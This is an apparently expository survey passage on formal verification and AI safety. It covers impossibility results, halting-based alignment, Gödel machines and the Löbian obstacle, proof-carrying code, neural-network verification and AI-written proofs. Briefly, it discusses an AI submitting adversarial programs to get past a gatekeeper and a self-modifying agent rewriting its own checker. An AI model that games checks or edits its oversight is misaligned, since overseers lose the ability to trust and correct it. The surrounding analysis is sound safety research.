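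No AI system can be safe, meaning it never gives a false answer, while also being trusted to be safe and able to answer every question that people can. To prove this, let A be a safe system that always finishes, and let G be a program that runs A on the question "Does G halt?" If A answers "yes", G enters an infinite loop. Otherwise G stops at once. A cannot answer "yes", because that would make the answer false. A therefore gives some other response, and G halts. People who trust A to be safe can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts, but A can never give that answer.

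Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that use randomness or may never finish, and to problems in planning and search. In one version, a program has a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but a safe system must abstain on that program unless the system runs for almost T steps. They also try a weaker notion of safety, in which the probability that the system answers "halts" only has to be within 0.25 of the program's probability of halting. A system that always finishes still has to abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

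The proofs are valid under these definitions, but people succeed where A fails only because they also assume that A is safe. A capable system can also prove "if A is safe, then G halts", but it cannot drop the condition, for much the same reason that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency.

Humans face the same limit when the roles are reversed. For example, a program could loop forever if a certain person declares that it halts, and stop otherwise. If that person never makes false claims, they cannot declare that it halts. The program therefore halts, and a machine built on the assumption that this person's claims are true can correctly say so. The result thus limits what any human or machine can truthfully say about a program that depends on their own answer.

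Unlike the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem, Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general. They acknowledge that practical systems could use less strict notions of safety and trust. Retraining A to answer correctly about G does not remove the limit, because the retrained A has its own G. Programs like G have to call the system that judges them, and Panigrahy and Sharan suggest this may become plausible for general-purpose systems.

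### Designing a system together with its proof

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. But they argue that this limit does not apply to systems built from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, combined only by operations that provably preserve it. This method produces infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it has the property.

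They illustrate this with a filter. A judge, a program that formalises the desired values, checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects the output, the filter returns another that the judge is known to accept. As long as the model and the judge both halt, the resulting system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the model outputs. The control envelope for the braking car is structured similarly, since full braking is always available when the controller may not accelerate.

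As Melo and colleagues recognise, the filter moves the difficulty to the judge. Someone has to write a program that recognises harmful outputs and find an acceptable replacement for every input. A judge that sees one output at a time also cannot enforce requirements that compare several runs, such as equal treatment of men and women.

Melo and colleagues propose that every AI system should be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts. If its input has L bits, a program can check all 2ᴸ inputs, so alignment with a given judge is decidable, though the check is usually impractical. A language model that runs in a loop as an agent may never stop, so they suggest a limit on the number of steps or a penalty that grows with time. They state that halting makes alignment decidable in principle but does not make a system aligned or its verification tractable.

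Verification can be undecidable even for programs that halt on every input, because inputs may have unlimited length. For example, a program might take an input n, run some Turing machine for n steps, and produce a forbidden output if the machine has halted by then. The program always halts, but no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever produces the forbidden output. The transformer encoders discussed earlier also halt on every input, and their satisfiability problem is undecidable for a similar reason. Programs that never halt can still be verified. The robot arm's controller runs forever and has a proof of safety a few lines long.

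A more general reply to the impossibility claims is that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary programs. They can design a system and its proof together, and change the design if the proof fails. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but programmers have always been able to write loops that are sure to stop, for example by having them count down from a fixed number.

This reply works less well for trained neural networks, because training sets their weights to improve performance, not to make a proof easier. Designers can still prove that an envelope of permitted behaviour is safe and then check that the network stays inside it, as Teuber and colleagues did for aircraft collision avoidance. Where that check failed, it failed because of how the network behaved, not because of undecidability.

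### What remains impossible

Some verifiers do have to check programs that other people or machines wrote. Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which decides from the code whether each program may run. A requirement is confirmable if some algorithm eventually accepts every program that meets it and no others. The algorithm may run forever on programs that don't meet the requirement.

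| Requirement | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, for limited time and a limited number of requests | Yes | Yes |

Algorithms can confirm that programs meet a requirement about visible behaviour only if, for each program that meets it, some finite record of events is enough to prove this. A record that includes a forbidden action proves a violation, but a record without one doesn't rule out a later violation. For secrecy, suppose a program publishes 0 immediately for one value of the secret, but runs a long computation before publishing 0 for the other. The outputs are the same if and only if the computation halts, so watching the program may not show whether it leaks the secret.

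The results in the table are stronger than Rice's theorem, which only rules out an algorithm that decides every case. If compliance is not confirmable, every sound proof system with checkable proofs leaves some compliant program without a proof. For forbidden actions, Pérez-Acle constructs such a program. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound checker cannot accept such a certificate, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the checker's code. As with G, anyone who already knows that the checker is sound can prove the program safe by other means.

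A time limit makes the last row of the table decidable, but deciding it can still be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about the first T steps needs roughly T steps itself on some programs. In the worst case, it is therefore no faster than running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action. Similarly, a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory needs at least about m bits itself. Melo and colleagues make the stronger claim that verifying any finite computer takes a much larger one. Their claim is too strong for a particular design, because a short proof may cover a machine with a huge number of states.

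These are worst-case results, as Großmann also acknowledges of the results cited against alignment. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs and is not typical. If the programs come from an AI system that may be trying to pass the check, however, the adversarial programs are the ones that matter.

A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by refusing some safe programs. Pérez-Acle distinguishes programs that the gatekeeper must admit from those that it may but need not admit. The gatekeeper then needs a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. No gatekeeper can fulfill a company's promise to admit every safe program, but a simple text search is enough if the company promises only to admit every program whose text contains no command for the forbidden action.

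## A self-modifying agent that acts only on proofs

A cautious designer might let an agent rewrite its own code only after the agent has proved that the change is an improvement. If the rewritten agent will also act on proofs, the original agent has to prove that such proofs can be trusted, and a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove this about itself.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-modifying agent that acts only on proofs. Its initial code contains a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and a proof searcher. The searcher derives theorems from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and a utility function. The utility function adds up expected rewards and subtracts a penalty for computing. The code can include axioms about itself without circularity, because a program can contain instructions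 for printing its own text.

The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof of a target theorem:

utility of switching to the replacement at time t > utility of continuing with the current code.

When it finds both, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher. Most steps in these proofs are ordinary deductions, but one rule lets the machine record its current memory contents as a theorem. This rule is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

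Continuing with the current code includes continuing to search, so the target theorem compares the replacement with every alternative that the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, each rewrite is globally optimal for the given utility function. The axioms also have to be true, because consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly.

Some target theorems have short proofs. For example, if the machine starts with a general method that needs long preparation, and pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest possible reward, a short proof shows that it would do better to stop preparing and start pressing. The machine has to ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement, a limit Schmidhuber accepts. It is harder for the machine to approve a replacement that itself acts on proofs, which the lever-pressing program does not.

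### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory with an algorithm for recognising its axioms and enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC. Write □φ for the formula "T proves φ". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can therefore guarantee the truth of its own proofs of φ only if it already proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The extended theory proves that T does not prove φ, and therefore that adding "not φ" to T creates no contradiction. It thus proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. The extended theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

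### A parent, a successor and a button

Suppose a parent agent is considering whether to hand control to a successor, and both reason in T. The successor will receive an observation o and then search for a proof in T of Safe(o), which means "pressing the button after observation o does no harm". It presses the button if it finds a proof and otherwise does nothing, which is harmless. The parent hands over control only if it can prove in T that the successor will do no harm. The obvious argument has three steps:

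1. If the successor presses the button after o, then T proves Safe(o). The parent can derive this from the successor's code.
2. If T proves Safe(o), then Safe(o) is true.
3. So if the successor presses the button after o, pressing it does no harm.

Step 2 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is Safe(o). By Löb's theorem, T proves this step only for observations where it already proves Safe(o). Suppose one possible observation is a red warning light, and pressing the button would then do harm. If T is sound, it does not prove Safe(red), so it does not prove step 2 for the red light.

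No other argument helps. If the successor searches through all proofs, it presses the button exactly when T proves Safe(o), so step 3 is equivalent to step 2. The parent also can't prove that the successor will find no proof of Safe(red). Proving that would show that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. The parent therefore cannot approve the successor, even though the successor is harmless and applies the parent's own standard of proof.

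Anyone who believes that T is sound can approve the successor immediately. To do the same, the parent would need to assume that T's theorems of this form are true, but T cannot prove that they are. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named this problem the Löbian obstacle. The paper calls agents that approve very similar successors "tiling" agents, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

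Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. Schmidhuber had suggested that it may be easy to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds are improvements, and a general proof of that needs the missing assumption.

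A real successor can search only proofs up to some length. T can then settle step 2 for any given observation by checking all those proofs, but this means the parent does the successor's work in advance. Löb's theorem also doesn't limit how long the proof of φ may be. If that proof can be much longer than the proof of □φ → φ, a parent with limited time might be able to approve a successor's conclusion that it couldn't reach directly. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the size of this difference in proof length as an open problem.

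### The danger of too much trust

A theory that includes the axiom "whatever this theory proves is true" is inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares describe what can go wrong for an agent with that much trust in itself. Its only goal is for somebody to press a certain button at some time. At each step it can press the button or wait, and it reasons, "If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have proved that it will be pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I can wait." The situation is the same at every step, so the agent waits forever.

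This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button, because it cannot assume that its later proofs will be correct and so cannot complete the argument for waiting. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must therefore avoid reintroducing the paradox.

### Stronger theories and a limited horizon

The simplest solution gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₇ can prove step 2 for a successor that uses T₆. The chain reaches T₀ after seven rewrites of this kind and allows no more. The designer still has to accept T₇ on grounds outside the chain. Fallenstein and Soares note that its consistency follows from an additional axiom of set theory, the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

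They also use an infinite sequence of sound theories, constructed by Fallenstein, in which each theory proves that certain theorems of the next one are true. An agent can then rewrite itself indefinitely, but these theorems must have the form "for every n, ψ(n)", where an algorithm can check ψ(n) for each n. This form includes "for every n, there is no accident in the first n steps" but not "at some time somebody presses the button". The designer again has to establish from outside that the theories are sound.

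Another method, parametric polymorphism, keeps a single theory and adds a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. The new axioms state that if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. Suppose an agent and its successor both act only on proofs that no accident will happen within κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the axioms guarantee κ − 1 steps without an accident after the successor takes over. If the handover takes one safe step, the total is κ safe steps, which is what the agent had to prove.

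The same argument works for every later successor. A comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that such agents never discover anything about κ, so the chain of successors does not end. However, the theory cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so the agent never proves its successors safe for even one step. An outside observer can prove by induction that the axioms are true for κ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and conclude that no accident ever happens. The method also works only for goals of avoiding something, since "somebody presses the button within κ steps" is false when κ = 0.

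### Probability instead of proof

Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that it can nevertheless contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a system assigns to those sentences, as MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reports. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) They proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the following principle for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

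if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system is thus certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not of their exact values. Consider a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the system would be certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. Hence P(G) = 1, and G is false. The system is certain that P(G) is below 1 and also certain that it exceeds 0.9, 0.99 and every other fraction below 1. These beliefs are consistent because P(G) can be infinitesimally less than 1 in a non-standard model.

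This approach replaces the truth predicate with probabilities and relies on a reflection principle to make the system trustworthy. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves that if this principle holds of a system from outside, the system must assign probability 0 to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy an internal version of the principle. The proof that such a system exists also gives no way to compute its probabilities, and Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form.

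Logical induction, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, is a computable method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these probabilities while risking a limited amount. The algorithm therefore comes to assign high probability to the statement that T has no short proof of a contradiction, long before it could check all the short proofs. It also learns to rely on its own later probabilities. It calibrates its probabilities against what T eventually proves, so it does not need a notion of truth. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they do not limit the error in the agent's judgement of any particular rewrite.

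In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) also drop the requirement of proof. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next.

Another option is to weaken the logic. Löb's theorem relies on three principles: T can prove that its theorems are closed under logical consequence, that whatever is provable is provably provable, and, for each of its theorems, that the theorem is provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge, including the one used for the muddy children, satisfy the corresponding principles and become inconsistent once their language contains self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency by assuming less about what agents know and believe.

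The self-improving systems built so far mostly rely on experiments. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), the Darwin, Huxley and Red Queen Gödel machines all replace proof with empirical or learned evidence of improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that requires a statistical certificate for each change and limits the risk of error across the whole series of changes. Such a system can still accept a harmful change, and a stricter limit makes it miss more improvements.

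### Does safety survive the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita approaches self-modification from computability theory. One step of modification is an operator Φ, an algorithm that turns any program x into another program Φ(x). The persistence theorem concerns a safety property P of the function a program computes, and it makes four assumptions:

- A program that never returns anything lacks P.
- If two programs compute the same function, their modified versions also compute the same function.
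- Φ turns a program that never returns anything into a program that lacks P.
- Φ turns at least one program that has P into a program that lacks it.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether x and Φ(x) agree on P, meaning that both have it or both lack it.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to this agreement. By the second assumption, whether x and Φ(x) agree depends only on the function that x computes, so agreement is a semantic property. It is non-trivial because the program that never returns anything has it and the program in the fourth assumption does not. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) agree.

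Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if a program is known to have P, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will have P. This does not follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In that example, P means "returns an answer for every input", and Φ changes a program so that it returns an answer only for input 0. Every program that has P therefore loses it at the next step, so for programs known to have P the answer is always "no". The undecidability comes entirely from programs that are not known to have or lack P.

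The theorem also does not stop an agent from accepting only changes that come with a proof. Suppose the agent replaces x with x′ only if a sound checker accepts a proof that x′ has P, and otherwise keeps x. Then a program with P never turns into one without it, so the fourth assumption fails. If the first version has P, every later version has it by induction, however often the agent's behaviour changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) likewise proves that no universal certifier of improvements exists, and describes the Gödel machine as a gate that admits only changes with proofs.

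A sound checker is correct about every change it accepts, so Gumbau Mezquita's objection that nothing guarantees in general that this design's repeated checks are correct doesn't apply to those changes. Gumbau Mezquita is right, though, to count it as a drawback that the checker may fail to accept some safe changes, and another that the agent has to wait while it works.

The induction assumes that the checker stays the same and that its theory is sound. The designer has to judge that soundness from outside the theory. If the agent can also rewrite the checker, each proof has to cover whatever the new checker will accept, and the Löbian obstacle returns when the new checker uses the same theory. The designer can avoid this by putting the checker where the agent cannot change it, but then the agent can never improve it.

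## Code shipped with a proof: safety by typing rules or by behaviour

A system can also refuse to run ordinary software unless it comes with a proof. George Necula and Peter Lee wanted operating systems to run untrusted programs inside the kernel, the part of the system with full access to memory. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes their scheme, called proof-carrying code, in which the kernel publishes a safety policy and each program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.

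### What the producer proves and the consumer checks

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) divides the work between a code producer and a code consumer. The producer compiles the program and proves the machine code safe, which may be slow and need human help. The consumer checks the proof once and can then run the code any number of times without further checks.

The consumer runs a verification condition generator, a program that goes through the machine code and builds the logical formula the proof must establish. For example, if an instruction loads a word from the address in register 1, the formula includes the condition that this address is readable. The consumer then checks the producer's proof. If it establishes the whole formula, the code obeys the policy. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the code is still safe.

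Necula tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network packets an application receives. Filters written by hand in assembly language ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in BPF, a standard system that interpreted filters and checked their memory accesses as they ran.

The producer often needs typing rules to prove that an address is readable, such as "if v points to a pair of integers, then addresses v and v + 1 are readable and contain integers". Necula's policy for such programs included these rules as axioms, and a separate argument justified them. A mistake in a rule would let unsafe code through even if the proof checker worked perfectly. *A Syntactic Approach to Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Hamid, Shao and colleagues, 2002) reports that other researchers had found a serious bug in the typing rules of Special J, a later system of this kind.

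Foundational proof-carrying code removes the typing rules from the trusted base. The consumer's logic contains only general mathematics, a description of the machine and the safety policy, so the producer has to prove that the typing rules are sound. Researchers have done this in two ways, which differ in what it means for a program to have a type.

### One expression and two meanings of "well typed"

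Consider the expression

if true then 5 else 'a'.

The expression always returns the integer 5. Under the usual typing rule for conditionals, "if c then e₁ else e₂" has type A if c is a Boolean and both e₁ and e₂ have type A. Here one branch is an integer and the other a character, so the rule does not apply and a type checker rejects it.

Syntactic typing, written ⊢ e : A, means that the typing rules derive type A for the expression e. Semantic typing, written ⊨ e : A, means that e never gets stuck when it runs and that any value it returns belongs to A. An expression is stuck if it is not a finished value and the language defines no next step for it, as with 5 + 'a'.

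| Expression | Type by the rules | Type by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| if true then 5 else 7 | integer | integer |
| if true then 5 else 'a' | none | integer |
| if false then 5 else 'a' | none | character |
| 5 + 'a' | none | none |

Syntactic type soundness is the theorem that a program never gets stuck if the rules give it a type. The standard proof uses two lemmas:

- Progress: a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step.
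- Preservation: if a well-typed expression takes a step, the result is also well typed.

"Well typed" is therefore an invariant, like "the guard is shut" for the robot arm. The expression with 'a' is not well typed at the start, so the theorem does not apply to it, even though its only step leads to 5, which is well typed.

Semantic type soundness treats each type as a set of behaviours and proves each typing rule as a theorem about those behaviours. For a conditional, suppose the condition runs safely and returns a Boolean, and both branches run safely and return only values in A. The conditional runs the condition and then one of the branches, so it also runs safely and returns only values in A. Once every rule is proved, induction on derivations shows that any expression e that the rules assign type A (⊢ e : A) also behaves as A requires (⊨ e : A). The definition of ⊨ includes safety,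 so every well-typed expression runs safely.

The expression "if true then 5 else 'a'" needs a separate one-line proof: it steps to 5, and 5 is an integer. The proved rule for addition then shows that "(if true then 5 else 'a') + 1" is safe too, although a type checker would reject both expressions.

A language designer could instead add the rule that a conditional whose condition is the word "true" has the type of its first branch. Progress and preservation would still hold, and the example would pass. But the rule would no longer apply if a programmer replaced "true" with a long computation that never returns "false". In a language that can express every computation, no sound set of checkable rules covers all safe programs. Semantic typing covers them by definition, but no algorithm can decide it, so people have to find the proofs.

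### Two foundations for machine code

*A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 1999) takes the semantic approach. It defines a type as a condition on a word and the memory it may point into. For example, "v points to a pair" means that v and v + 1 are readable addresses whose contents have the right types. Necula's axiom about pairs follows from this definition. Each producer can define a type system and prove its rules, so one consumer can accept code from compilers for different languages.

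Programs that create data are harder to handle. A program that writes to memory might overwrite part of an existing pair, making "register 1 points to a pair" false. Appel and Felty therefore keep track of which addresses are in use. They prove that values keep their types when the program writes only to unused addresses and when more addresses come into use. This argument does not cover mutable fields, which a program overwrites while they are in use. The method also could not handle types whose values contain functions that take arguments of the same type.

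Hamid and colleagues replaced these semantic models with a syntactic proof. They designed a typed assembly language and called a machine state well formed if it corresponds to a well-typed program in that language. Progress and preservation then show that every reachable state is well formed and obeys the policy. Each program's proof combines its typing derivation, which a type checker produces automatically, with a soundness proof written once for the language. Their system supports mutable fields, whereas the only semantic solution they knew of required extensive changes to the existing models.

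In Hamid and colleagues' version of the syntactic approach, each assembly instruction must correspond to exactly one machine instruction. A single "allocate memory" instruction would expand into several machine instructions and pass through states that match no well-typed program, so Hamid and colleagues split it in two. The method also cannot certify safe code that the typing rules cannot type, because that code has no corresponding well-typed program.

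### Unsafe code behind a safe interface

OCaml, Haskell and Rust all have operations that bypass the type checker, and programmers commonly use them inside libraries that are supposed to be safe to use. In *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024) argue that syntactic soundness is too weak a theorem because it covers only programs that are well typed throughout.

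One example is a library that issues numbered symbols using a private counter that starts at 0. One function returns the counter's current value as a new symbol and adds 1 to the counter. Another function asserts that a given symbol is less than the counter, and the program gets stuck if this is false. The typing rules cannot show that the assertion always holds, but a semantic proof can do so by interpreting the type "symbol" as the set of numbers below the current counter. New symbols belong to this set, and they stay in it because the counter only grows. Any well-typed program can therefore use the library safely.

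This proof assumes that no other code can change the counter, which syntactic soundness does not guarantee. To show this, Timany and colleagues add an operation called "gremlin", which either does nothing or sets some integer in memory to 0. Progress and preservation still hold, because the memory cell still contains an integer. But if gremlin resets the counter after the library has issued symbol 0, the assertion 0 < 0 fails. Java had a similar weakness before version 9, when programs could use its reflection feature to change any object's private data.

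The main argument for the syntactic approach is that it takes less work. Robin Milner's 1978 soundness theorem was semantic, but researchers struggled to extend its models to mutable memory and other common features. Syntactic proofs by progress and preservation need only elementary case analysis and extend easily to new features. In 2001, Andrew Appel and David McAllester found a simpler semantic method, step-indexing, which avoids circular definitions by defining how a value must behave for n steps in terms of how its parts behave for fewer steps. Amal Ahmed extended the method to mutable memory in a 2004 thesis, but the proofs were still laborious. As Timany and colleagues point out, Ahmed's proof of the rule for calling a function keeps track of three memory states, although the rule has nothing to do with memory.

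They recommend Iris, a logical framework in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), which handles most of this bookkeeping. Iris makes semantic proofs shorter, but somebody still has to verify each library that the type checker cannot handle. The type checker can establish semantic soundness for the rest of a program, because ⊢ e : A implies ⊨ e : A.

*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) applied this division of labour to Rust. Rust's type system restricts which parts of a program may use or change a piece of memory, but many of its libraries contain code marked "unsafe" that bypasses these restrictions. *RustBelt* gives the first machine-checked safety proof for a language that represents a realistic subset of Rust. For each library with unsafe code, it specifies what somebody must prove for the library to be a safe extension of the language, and it proves this for some of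 the most important Rust libraries. The theorem is about the model language, so it does not rule out bugs in the Rust compiler. Krebbers (2026) notes in *Mechanized verification of type systems using Iris* that progress and preservation nevertheless remain the standard method.

### When the untyped part is a neural network

A neural network raises a similar problem to an unsafe library. Ordinary typing rules can check the number of its inputs and outputs but not whether it steers a car safely, and the surrounding program depends on that behaviour. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, proposes extending proof-carrying code to programs that contain neural networks. The proof has three parts:

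1. The network has a certain property, stated in terms of its input and output vectors.
2. Any network with that property gives a controller with a related property, stated in real-world units.
3. Any controller with the real-world property makes the whole program safe.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, work through an example. A car drives along a road six metres wide in a crosswind. In each time step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The controller receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, both measured from the centre of the road, and changes the car's sideways speed by c(x, y). The real-world property is

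|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

In other words, the controller must stay within 1.25 of the simple formula y − 2x.

The third part of the proof is an induction. Let p be the car's current position and q its previous one. Without the controller or a change in the wind, the car would move as far as in the last step and reach 2p − q. The controller adds c(x, y) to this, and the change in the wind adds at most 1. Sensor errors make 2p − q differ from 2x − y by at most 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. So if the car's first two positions are on the road, all later ones are too.

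The network, however, does not receive its inputs in metres. Like most networks, it works best with inputs on a standard scale, so the program first converts x to a = (x + 4)/8 and y to b = (y + 4)/8. The property that the verifier has to check for the network f is therefore

2.75 < f(a, b) + 16a − 8b < 5.25 whenever a and b lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

An expert on cars could not easily tell whether this is the right condition. For networks that process images, the condition may involve tens of thousands of inputs. There is no practical way to connect the two properties, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. Developers usually write the specification separately for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and rely on their own judgement that the three versions agree.

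Vehicle is a specification language designed to close this gap. The user writes the condition once, in metres, together with the conversion. The compiler then produces a training objective that penalises violations, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for a theorem prover. Training with this objective does not guarantee that the network satisfies the condition, so Marabou still has to check it. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres. Vehicle cannot verify more than Marabou can, so it rejects specifications with non-linear conditions or alternating quantifiers.

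### Which parts still lack certificates

The theorem prover Agda treats the network as an unknown function that has the required property. To confirm this property, Vehicle looks up Marabou's stored result and compares the network file's current hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one recorded at verification. If somebody has retrained the network, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails. Matching hashes show only that the file is unchanged, so Marabou's answer could still be wrong.

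| Part of the argument | Evidence | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The network satisfies the condition on vectors | Marabou's stored answer | Marabou and Vehicle's record of the answer |
| The condition on vectors matches the one in metres | A checked proof about the translation method | The compiler that carries out the translation |
| The car stays on the road if the controller satisfies the condition in metres | A proof in the theorem prover | The prover and the model of the car |

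Marabou can produce certificates, and the checker written in Imandra can verify some of them, but Vehicle does not yet pass certificates to the theorem prover. Komendantskaya notes that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees have no certified checking. A theorem prover would need extensive libraries of probability theory to check their results.

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) connect Vehicle to three more theorem provers (Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) and prove the car safe in all four. They also use Rocq to prove that, in a model with continuous motion, a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues had already proved guarantees for unlimited time, but they used a pen-and-paper argument to combine the network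 result with the proof about motion. Only the Agda and Rocq versions can look up Vehicle's stored results, so in the other two provers a change to the network does not automatically invalidate the proof.

Putting the network itself into the theorem prover would reduce the trusted base, but the largest networks anyone had verified entirely inside such a prover had a few hundred units. Daggitt and colleagues consider the approach impractical, so they accept Vehicle's compiler as part of the trusted base. They give a written proof that the compiler's translation into the provers' languages preserves the meaning of a specification, but this proof assumes that the compiler's type checker and several other components are correct.

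## Programs and theorems that AI writes and proves

AI systems now write formal proofs that would once have taken experts years. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether ordinary language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 27% of the problems in Lean, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 82% in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier. A year later, Anthropic's model Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than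 175,000 modules passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers.

Nobody can read such proofs in full, so people rely on a program to check them. They also rely on the rest of the trusted base, which includes the formal statement and, for software, the runtime and the model of the machine. In 2026, researchers found faults in several of these parts.

### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

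Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem turned some of these tests into proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries.

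The property is essentially the same for every library. Each fuzz test has an entry point that passes the input to the library, and the proofs cover 239 entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The theorem is that the program exits normally on every input of less than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power 500 million such inputs, so a fuzzer can only ever try a tiny fraction of them. Proving this property also avoids the difficult step of specifying what each library should compute.

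OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how software converts existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and Claude then writes proofs for the proof assistant Rocq. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. They concern RISC-V machine code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them.

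While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and others were logic errors.

Claude also proved two results that go beyond the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published description. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how the standard interpreter, CPython, behaves. A proof can refer only to such a description, not to CPython itself, so the researchers also tested the description by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

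### What the no-crash theorems leave out

A theorem that a library never crashes can be true even if the library always returns the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The theorems also cover only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests reach.

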